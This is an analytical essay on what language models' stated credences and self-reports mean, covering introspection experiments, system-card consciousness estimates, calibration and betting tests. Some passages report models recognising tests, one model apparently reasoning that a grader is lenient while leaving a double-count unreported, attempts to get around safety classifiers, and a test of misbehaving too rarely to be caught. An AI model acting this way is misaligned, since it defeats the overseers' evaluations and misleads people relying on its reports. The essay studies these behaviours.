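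Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, detected and identified the concept about 20% of the time when he injected it at a suitable layer and strength. In the example he shows, the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes a similar safeguard in its grading, which requires the model to mention detecting a thought before or while naming the concept.

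Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a report introspective. Applied to a stated credence of 70%, they would require that

- the internal state really is one of about 70% confidence;
- a different state would have led to a different number;
- the model did not infer the number from text it had already written;
- the number comes from an internal representation *of* the state, not just from an impulse to write "7".

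A reasoning model that rereads its own written doubts and then writes "60%" fails the third condition, though its number may be useful. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth condition. He also warns that models may invent the extra detail in these reports, that they still usually fail, and that injection puts them in an unnatural situation.

In one experiment, a researcher put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when the researcher also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model said it was intentional. The model's judgment about whether it meant to write something therefore seems to depend on its earlier activations, and a researcher can make that judgment wrong by changing them.

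He also told models to think about a word, such as "aquariums", while copying an unrelated sentence, and this made the concept more active. Telling them *not* to think about it also raised the concept's activity above baseline, but by less. So an instruction that mentions an inner state can help to produce it. A researcher who asks whether a model is thinking about deception should therefore check what happens when the word "deception" appears in a prompt that doesn't ask about the model's thoughts.

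A denial can be even less reliable than a positive report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied any injection by default, but the researchers translated its intermediate activations into words and found clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

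Suppose half the trials contain an injection, and the model, when given the document, falsely reports an injection in 1% of the trials without one. If it says "yes", the probability of an injection is about 98%. If it says "no", the probability is still 38%. Without the document, a "no" leaves the probability at almost exactly 50%, so it provides almost no information. The prompt differs between the two cases, but the model's parameters are the same.

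### Does training improve access or only wording?

A model that reports its states better after training may have gained better access to them or only learned to describe what it could already detect. *Looking Inward* can't show which happened, because the researchers fine-tuned the models before comparing them. It does show that training a second model on facts about the first model's behaviour was not enough for it to match the first model's performance.

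Other results suggest that the reporting step matters a lot. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in Lindsey's exercises, and variants with the same pretraining that were later trained to avoid refusals did better. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the signal was already present when the model denied the injection, and giving the model a document made its reports more accurate without any training.

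The document may have improved more than the wording, though. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts and measured how much the model's replies revealed about which one it was. This rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give about 3.2 bits if the concepts were equally common. Comparing activations before and after training, as calibration training also requires, could show whether teaching a model to report planted states also strengthens the internal detection signal.

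### A published probability of being conscious

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a system card, a report on tests of the model. In an automated investigation described there, the model gave itself a "15-20% probability of being conscious" under a variety of prompts. It also expressed uncertainty about where that estimate came from and whether it was valid.

Later cards report a different probability, that the model is a moral patient, meaning its experiences or interests deserve moral consideration in their own right. The figures for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, and those for Claude Mythos 5.1 from that model's own *System Card* (2026), published in September.

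| Model | Question | Method | Stated probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | Conscious? | Automated investigation | 15–20% |
| Mythos 5 | Moral patient? | Automated interviews | 24% on average |
| Opus 5 | Moral patient? | Automated interviews | 41% on average |
| Opus 5 | Moral patient? | Three interviews with internal documents | 15–35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Moral patient? | Three interviews with internal documents | 25–35% |

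Anthropic thinks Opus 5's average was higher than Mythos 5's because Opus 5 was more willing to accept that something can be a moral patient without conscious experience. These numbers don't show that newer models are more confident of being conscious. Suppose two models both put their chance of being conscious at 20% and are certain that a conscious AI would be a moral patient, but disagree on the ethical question of whether a non-conscious AI would be one. If the first gives that a 5% chance, its total probability of being a moral patient is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24%. If the second gives it a 26% chance, its total is about 41%.

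How a model is asked also matters. Opus 5 gave lower estimates when interviewers let it read internal documents, including a draft of the system card. Anthropic suggests that the model may have anchored on Mythos 5's answers, which it had read. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi calls giving the model these documents "stacking the deck". But the documents might also have given it good reasons to change its mind, and three interviews are too few to tell.

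A model can state a probability consistently without it being accurate. Anthropic used another model to rate how consistent Opus 5's positions were across repeated interviews, and the average rating was 7.56 out of 10. Interviewers who tried to lead the model moved its ratings of its own situation by only 0.58 points on a seven-point scale. Either a real self-assessment or an answer learned in training could be this stable.

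Training affects how models talk about themselves. Anthropic interviewed successive versions of Opus 5 during its training. The pretrained version gave much more varied and sometimes incoherent answers than later versions, and most views settled early in the training that followed. Anthropic says that broader training indirectly shapes self-reports even when it doesn't target them.

In the automated interviews, Opus 5 called its reports unreliable in 96.9% of its responses, and in 74.1% it said it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic doesn't treat these remarks as evidence of distortion, because the training data may contain similar arguments. All three instances of Mythos 5.1 that read a draft of that reasoning objected to it. Anthropic's explanation seems reasonable, but it applies equally to the models' probabilities about themselves, since the training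 data also discuss whether AI systems are conscious.

A model's answer of "15%" is evidence about whether it is conscious only if a conscious model would be more or less likely to write it than an otherwise similar model that wasn't conscious. Nobody knows whether this is true. The number does show what this version of the model tends to write in reply to these prompts.

### Should developers use these reports?

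Researchers can use self-reports without assuming they are true. During Opus 5's later training, the share of its responses that leaned against Anthropic's right to create it rose from 0% to 18% and then fell to 9%. Anthropic says it didn't aim for this change and doesn't know what caused it. Asking the same questions at regular intervals revealed an effect of training that Anthropic might otherwise have missed.

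Robert Long, a philosopher who directs Eleos AI Research, defends asking models about their welfare even though he thinks their answers should be treated with some skepticism. As *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* reports, he argues that models' testimony may become more meaningful as they become more capable, and that asking now sets a precedent in case AI does become conscious. Lindsey's results give the first reason some support, since the most capable models he tested did best. But getting better at detecting a planted concept such as "bread" doesn't establish that a model could detect consciousness.

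The same article suggests that a developer asking its model about itself may be like a pastry chef asking his croissant if it's flaky. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* objects more specifically that Claude Opus 4.7 appears to have learned to give approved answers about itself. Thezvi likewise suspects that training lowers the probability models give of being conscious. He considers higher probabilities a good sign because he thinks models have reason to report that they are conscious and will do so unless something stops them. But training on human writing, in which nearly every speaker is conscious, could also raise the numbers. Readers can't correct for the bias without knowing its direction and size.

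Some controls would make the reports more informative. Researchers can vary the interviewer's slant, compare versions from different stages of training, and exclude self-reports from the training reward. They can also give a different model public documents about the first and ask it to predict the first model's answers. If it predicts them equally well, the reports are no evidence that the first model has privileged access to its own states.

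Another control is to check whether the model's stated probability fits its choices. When Anthropic offered models a choice between being more helpful and improving their own circumstances, Opus 5 chose the improvement in 41% of cases and Mythos 5 in 27%. Opus 5 had also stated a higher probability of being a moral patient. But Mythos 5.1 chose the improvement in only 25% of cases, although its estimates in the interviews with documents were, if anything, higher than Opus 5's. Three models are too few to show a relationship, and a difference in tone that affected both the estimates and the choices could produce one anyway.

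### Predictions that change the model's behaviour

Asking a model what it will do can change what it does. Suppose an agent deletes a file in 20% of runs when nobody asks beforehand how likely it is to do so. When someone does ask, it answers "5%", and having that answer in the conversation makes it more careful, so it deletes the file in only 5% of runs. Its prediction is accurate for the runs in which someone asked but too low for the rest.

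A researcher who wants to know how a model behaves when nobody asks for a prediction can question one copy and observe others. *Looking Inward* did this by testing models' predictions about hypothetical prompts. If users will always ask first, the right target is the fixed point, which is the probability that remains accurate after the model states it. How much stating a probability changes behavior in practice is uncertain. Kumaran and Sanz-Guerrero and their colleagues found that models tend to stand by answers that appear to be their own. This suggests that a written prediction could influence later actions, but those experiments concerned answers to questions.

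A model also can't necessarily make a stated probability come true by trying. Anthropic told models to take a certain action 1% of the time, to see whether they could misbehave too rarely for tests to catch. When Mythos 5.1 had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in three set-ups of 4,000 attempts each, though a 1% rate would have meant about 40 times per set-up. When the prompt supplied a random string or a procedure for making one, the model did sometimes take the action, but less than 1% of the time.

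### When a model recognises a test

A question about deleting files may suggest to a model that someone is testing it. If the model behaves more carefully in tests, its predictions about its own behavior may be accurate in tests but wrong in real use. For example, a model might state a 99% probability of following the rules, and follow them in 99% of test runs but only 90% of real ones. A researcher who checked the stated probability against more test runs would find it accurate and miss that it is too high for real use.

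The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Opus 5 before release, found that all the models it examined could tell its tests from real use when prompted. The institute said it was unclear whether models act on this recognition without mentioning it, though some evidence suggests they can.

A model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed the test. Anthropic examined this in Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words. The researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test during a contrived scenario that tests for blackmail. The model then almost stopped mentioning that it might be in a test, but the oracle's descriptions still showed signs of recognition fairly often. That rate may be inflated, because a transcript counted if any of 50 sampled tokens showed a sign. If the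 oracle produced false positives on 2% of tokens, independently each time, 64% of transcripts would count even if the model never recognised the test.

A similar tool found Opus 5 apparently reasoning about a grader that nobody had mentioned. While checking expenses, the model noticed that it might count one receipt twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would note the overlap, but the tool translated its activations at that point as "maybe the grader is lenient". The final report included the double-counted total and didn't mention the overlap. If the translation is right, the model was considering what a grader would accept, much like Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator. Anthropic took these activations from an earlier version of the model and mostly examined transcripts it had already flagged as concerning, so the example doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

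Comparing self-predictions with behaviour in real use would avoid relying on tests, but it is difficult for rare actions. Anthropic's monitoring found Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. If the true rate were 0.01%, a developer would need to examine about 10,000 outputs to expect one case, and far more to tell whether a prediction of 0.01% was more accurate than one of 0.02%.

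## What operational meaning can a model's stated credence have?

When we check a prediction of 0.01% against thousands of monitored outputs, we treat the number as a frequency. But a user who sees "70%" beside the answer "the Loire" may take it to mean something else, such as how strongly the model believes the answer or how much she should rely on it.

People's probabilities can be ambiguous too. *What's this probability you're reporting?*, a forum post, describes an imagined exchange in which someone assigns 90% to a claim, hears that this is very confident, and replies that he only meant his "inside view" according to his models. The post argues that nobody can tell what the 90% refers to unless he says which models he means and how he combines them. One commenter recommends offering a bet, because both sides then have to agree on what would settle the matter. Another objects that taking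 a bet is a decision, not a belief.

An operational meaning ties a number to a procedure or observable consequence that could show the number to be right or wrong. The 70% could have at least six such meanings, and it can be right under one and wrong under another.

### A frequency

On the frequency reading, "70%" means that 70% of the claims to which a given procedure assigns 70% are true. The procedure includes the model version, the prompt and the sampling settings. If only 50 of 100 such claims turned out to be true, the 70% figure would almost certainly be wrong, since chance would rarely move the count more than about 9 from 70.

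This meaning applies to a group of claims, and any one claim belongs to many groups. Suppose 70 of the 100 claims were true, including 48 of the 60 about history (80%) and 22 of the 40 about geography (55%). The 70% is correct for the whole set, but 55% would be a better guide for a user asking a geography question about the Loire.

A stated credence can also match the frequency of correct answers and still give the user almost no information. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. The first writes "70%" beside every answer. The second writes "95%" beside 500 answers, of which 475 are correct, and "45%" beside the other 500, of which 225 are correct. Both models are perfectly calibrated. A reader with time to check 500 of the first model's answers has to pick them at random, and will find about 150 of the 300 mistakes. If she checks the second model's 45% answers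 instead, she will find 275. The average Brier penalty is 0.21 for the first model and about 0.15 for the second.

Some real models state credences that are neither calibrated nor informative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. They answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

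### A betting or acting rate

A stated credence of 70% could instead mean that the model chooses whatever has the highest expected value at a probability of 0.7. If the model refused to pay $60 for a bet that returns $100 if the event happens, that would show the stated credence was wrong, provided the offer hadn't changed the model's credence or affected the event.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They got each model's probabilities for 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, both from a written number and from the probabilities of the tokens for "true" and "false". In a separate prompt, they showed the model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and told it to bet in line with its own estimate.

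They also told the model what to maximise, either expected money or the expected logarithm of its wealth. For the logarithm, a bettor with credence *p* facing a market probability *m* below *p* should stake this share of her money on "yes":

(*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

At a credence of 0.7 and a market probability of 0.5, that comes to $40.

Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were on average further from the best bet than a stake of zero would have been. Poor arithmetic doesn't fully explain these failures. When the event was the toss of a fair coin and the market priced heads at 0.25 or 0.75, every model except Gemma 2 picked the right side each time, and GPT-4o and the two Gemini models also staked exactly the right amount.

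The bet prompt asked for a fresh estimate after showing the market price, so the bet may reflect a different credence from the stated one. Seeing a market at 0.5 could reasonably lower a model's credence from 0.7 to 0.6, which would reduce the best stake from $40 to $20. But this kind of update would explain a bet on "no" only if the model's credence fell below the market price. Near ties also complicate the count of bets on the wrong side, because a model that states 0.51 against a market at 0.50 needs only a tiny change to switch sides.

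The bets were at least consistent with each other. The side a model chose under one goal correlated at around 0.85 to 0.90 with the side it chose under the other. The models may have bet on a steady estimate that differs from the stated one. However, a general tendency to bet "yes" would also make the bets agree, and the bet prompt that Pal and colleagues print gives a worked example only for a "yes" bet.

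Models whose token probabilities were better calibrated tended to bet less in line with them, with rank correlations of −0.46 and −0.25. Seven models are far too few to establish a trend, but a model's probabilities can evidently match observed frequencies well and still be a poor guide to how it acts.

Pal and colleagues suggest having a model state its belief before it acts. In another of their experiments, where a user challenged the model's answers, telling models to state their confidence made most of them defend confident answers more consistently than doubtful ones. Asking for a stated belief may be a good way to make a system more predictable. As a measurement, though, it has the problem Croson found with people, because a model may act differently after stating a number than it would if nobody had asked.

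In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for beliefs and actions in separate conversations. They gave GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, and fever or persistent crying in children. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability of a condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers made no assumption about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

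Their main test checks whether a model acts on the credence it states. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, and 30 of them have it. If 30% is the credence it acts on, it can't distinguish the ill patients in this group from the healthy ones, so it should diagnose the condition equally often in both. If it diagnoses 15 of the 30 ill patients but only 7 of the 70 healthy ones, it is using information that its stated probability left out.

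All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but the failures varied in size. Adding the true outcome to the stated probability improved predictions of the model's action by up to 23%, but in four combinations the improvement was not reliably above zero. Some of the failures may come from noise. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the stated probability varied with a standard deviation of about 0.1. A model that acts on a steady credence but reports it with random error would also fail the test, because the outcome carries information about the credence that the noisy report lacks.

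The models more often met a weaker requirement, that a higher stated probability should never make a model less inclined to choose "yes" over "no". Only Llama 4 Scout significantly violated it, on the diabetes cases. Violations were more common when one of the two actions was deferring, though GPT-5 with high reasoning had none.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models how their stated probabilities would be scored. In one version the penalty was the distance between the probability and the outcome, which rewards claiming certainty, but the probabilities from GPT-5 with high reasoning moved by only about 0.06, less than they varied between repeats of the standard question. One would expect this if the model was giving its estimate rather than the number that would score best, although it may have ignored the sentence about scoring.

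These tests can refute, but not confirm, that a stated probability is the credence a rational agent acts on. An agent that reports random numbers and takes random actions would pass the main test. Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities often capture most of what matters for a decision, but that one has to check this for each model and task.

### A reading of an internal state

On this reading, "70%" is right if the model is in the state that 70% stands for and that state produced the number. An experimenter could refute it by showing that the number stays the same when the state is changed, or that the number changes when the state doesn't. Kumaran and colleagues ran this kind of test by swapping activations. They found a state just after the answer that influences the rating, though it may be closer to a readiness to commit than to a belief that the answer is true.

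The state may also not be a single quantity. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence correlated with calibrated answer probability at only about 0.3 to 0.4, although both helped to predict abstention. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a related finding that activations encode a signal related to calibration and a signal for the stated number in orthogonal directions.

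*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes results suggesting that stated confidence imitates the language of the training text and doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty. The swaps are evidence that imitation isn't the whole explanation in Gemma 3, because they changed the rating without changing any of the words the model had seen.

A reading of a model's internal state also needs a scale, because nothing in a network labels one pattern of activations "70%" and another "60%". An experimenter can set the scale by how often answers are correct when the model is in a given state, or by how the model acts in that state. The reading's percentages therefore come from measured accuracy or behavior. The reading can still show whether the stated credence depends on a state that existed before the question.

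### The credence a model has once asked

The number could report the elicited credence, the one the model holds when asked in this particular way. Rabinowicz and Eriksson interpret betting prices similarly, as reflecting the credence a person would have if she faced the bet. On this reading, any effect of the question on the credence is part of what is measured.

A single reply can still be wrong on this reading. If 100 fresh copies of the model, asked in the same way, average 55%, then a reply of 70% was unrepresentative. A steady bias is harder to detect. If every copy writes "70%" when its elicited credence is 50%, detecting the bias requires another measure from the same point in the conversation, such as what a copy does after reading the same question.

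A drawback of this definition is that two ways of asking no longer measure the same thing. If one prompt yields 70% and a paraphrase yields 62%, both numbers can be correct, and the user can't infer from either what the model's credence would be without the prompt. The phrase "in this way" also has to cover the layout of the conversation, since models are more confident in an answer that appears to be their own.

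### A forecast that stays accurate once stated

When a forecast can influence an event, "70%" could mean that the event has a probability of 0.7 once people have heard the forecast. The number is then a fixed point, like the 0.6 in the bank run example. To refute a claim of this kind, one would publish many such forecasts in similar circumstances and count how often the events happened.

Requiring each forecast to be a fixed point is similar to requiring published forecasts to be calibrated, but stricter. Suppose a newspaper gives each of a hundred banks a 60% chance of a run, and publication leaves half of them with a 50% chance and half with a 70% chance. About 60 banks will have a run, so the forecasts are calibrated, but none is a fixed point because no bank's chance is 60% after publication. Only someone who can tell the two groups apart will notice the discrepancy.

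And since some events have no fixed point or several, this reading doesn't always determine what to say.

### Advice to a listener

The last candidate meaning is what a listener should believe on hearing the number, given the track record of the procedure that produced it. The number need not be accurate as a probability. It could be a grade from A to F, as long as the listener knows how often answers with each grade were correct.

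Suppose a developer checks 1,000 of a model's answers and finds that 600 were right. The model wrote "90%" beside 400 of them, and 280 of those (70%) were right. It wrote "60%" beside the other 600, and 320 of those were right. Someone who sees "90%" beside the model's answer to a similar question, and knows nothing else about it, should have 70% credence that the answer is right.

If she took the 90% at face value, she might pay $80 for a bet that returns $100 if the answer is right. She would expect to gain $10 per bet but would lose $10 on average, or $4,000 over 400 bets. Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 also lowers the average Brier penalty for these answers from 0.25 to 0.21.

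The corrected figure is an estimate. With 280 right out of 400, a 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.65 to 0.74. If the record had only 20 answers at "90%", and 14 were right, the interval would run from about 0.48 to 0.85.

It also depends on the new questions being like the old ones. In the record, "90%" appeared beside 47% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so it was about 1.56 times as likely to appear beside a right answer as beside a wrong one. Suppose the listener's questions are much harder, and the model gets only 20% of them right. If the ratio stays the same, hearing "90%" raises the odds of a right answer from 0.25 to about 0.39, so her credence should be about 0.28. The ratio may well change too, and she would need new data to find out.

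*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, objects that this sort of calibration comes from outside the model. That is a fair criticism of the model as a judge of its own answers, but a listener with a good record has no reason to care where the calibration comes from. She can't, however, add information that the stated credences lack. If a model writes "90%" beside every answer, the best she can do is replace each 90% with the model's overall accuracy, which she could have used without asking for credences.

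### How the meanings withstand each kind of change

| Meaning of the number | If asking changes the model's state | If stating the number changes the event | If reward changes the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | Holds if the record comes from the same way of asking | Holds if the record comes from published numbers | Needs a new record |
| Acting rate | May describe only a model that has been asked | The bet or action may change the outcome | Needs new tests of both numbers and actions |
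| Internal state | May differ from the state before the question | Can be a correct reading and a false forecast | The state, the number or the link between them may be new |
| Credence once asked | Holds by definition | Can be a correct report and a false forecast | Belongs to the old model only |
| Fixed point | Holds if the effect of asking is included | Holds by definition, if a fixed point exists | The target changes only if the event depends on the model, but the new model may miss it |
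| Advice | Holds if the record comes from the same way of asking | Holds while listeners react as they did before | Needs a new record |

The advice reading has a further problem when listeners influence the event. Suppose depositors learn that a newspaper's "90%" has meant 70% and stop panicking when they see it. The 70% figure comes from a time when depositors still panicked, so their learning of it has made it out of date.

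A model's activations from before the question offer the best chance of recovering its prior credence. Frequency records can't recover it, however long they are, because every number in them comes from a model that has already been asked.

### Does credence need a procedure to define it?

The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that credence should be a primitive notion, not defined by any procedure. They considered the main attempts to reduce credences to bets, to measure them by bets or to derive them from preferences, and found that each fails. Their best-known example is a Zen monk who has no preferences. He may be more confident of rain than of snow, but he doesn't care about winning money or staying dry, so none of his choices reveal this. If he has credences without preferences, a credence can't consist in a pattern of preferences. Eriksson and Hájek think we understand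 the concept through its place in our best theory of rational belief and decision. On this view, bets may still provide evidence of a credence, but they don't define it.

In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott (2021) defends the older approach, which goes back to Ramsey's idea that a degree of belief is roughly how far we are prepared to act on it. Elliott complains that people now often dismiss this approach as behaviouristic without considering it. An operationalist can say that the monk's states count as credences because they *would* guide his choices if he came to want something. She can also ask what a claim about credence means when every test is set aside. If a developer insists that a model's credence is 0.7, although its answers at that level are right half the time, it acts as if the probability were 0.5, and nothing in its activations corresponds to 0.7, it is hard to see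 what the developer is still asserting.

Like the monk, a language model has no use for money, so Pal and colleagues tried to supply a preference by telling the model to maximise its imaginary wealth. When the model then bets against its stated number, either the number wasn't its credence or the instruction didn't give it the preference.

Eriksson and Hájek's view is a useful warning against treating any one procedure as decisive, because any of these measures can fail while a credence stays the same. But a reader can't check a published number against a primitive notion. She needs to know what would count as an error, and the operationalist is right about that. The two positions are compatible if credence itself stays primitive and the stated number gets its meaning from tests.

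Users often don't need to settle whether the model believes anything. Frequencies, fixed points and advice don't require beliefs, since a barometer could provide all three. An acting rate requires only that the model's choices fit the number, so Yamin and colleagues can test it without taking a position on whether models have beliefs in any deeper sense. An internal reading requires a belief only if we call the state a credence rather than a signal that predicts correct answers. Only the elicited credence always requires the model to have credences, even if it forms them only when asked.

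### What to publish with the number

To interpret a stated credence, a reader needs to know the exact wording of the request, including the scale. Yamin and colleagues found that an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning moved stated probabilities by about 0.19 on average, twice the variation between repeats of the standard question. If the model answered in phrases such as "likely", the reader also needs to know who converted them into numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that language models read the same phrase as a higher probability when they believed the statement it accompanied.

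The order matters because asking a model for its confidence before it answers can affect the answer, while asking afterwards has it judge a finished answer. In Meyer and colleagues' test, DeepSeek Flash stated lower confidence when asked afterwards. The publisher should also say whether the model was shown the answer as its own or as somebody else's.

The model version identifies which parameters the record describes, since a product can keep its name while its developer retrains the model behind it.

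A reader who knows the training reward can tell whether the stated credences are likely to be too high or too low, and whether the model could have earned more reward by deliberately answering wrongly. The reader can also tell whether the developer trained the credence to match accuracy, agreement between samples or the approval of human raters. Developers often keep the reward secret, and the reader then has to rely more on the validation record.

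That record should include the validation set's subjects, difficulty and number of cases. For events that people can influence, it should also include whether anyone had seen the forecasts. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found that overconfidence depended on the task and wasn't a fixed property of each model. It also reports how often a model gave a confidence that the researchers could parse. This is worth copying because leaving out the unusable replies can make a procedure look more reliable than it is.

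A usable entry for the Loire might record that a named version of the model answered the question, was then asked "How likely is it that this answer is correct, from 0 to 100%?", and replied 70%. It would add that the training reward was correctness minus the Brier penalty, and that 228 of the 400 geography answers to which this version had given 70% were right. The reader would then know to give the answer a credence of about 0.57.
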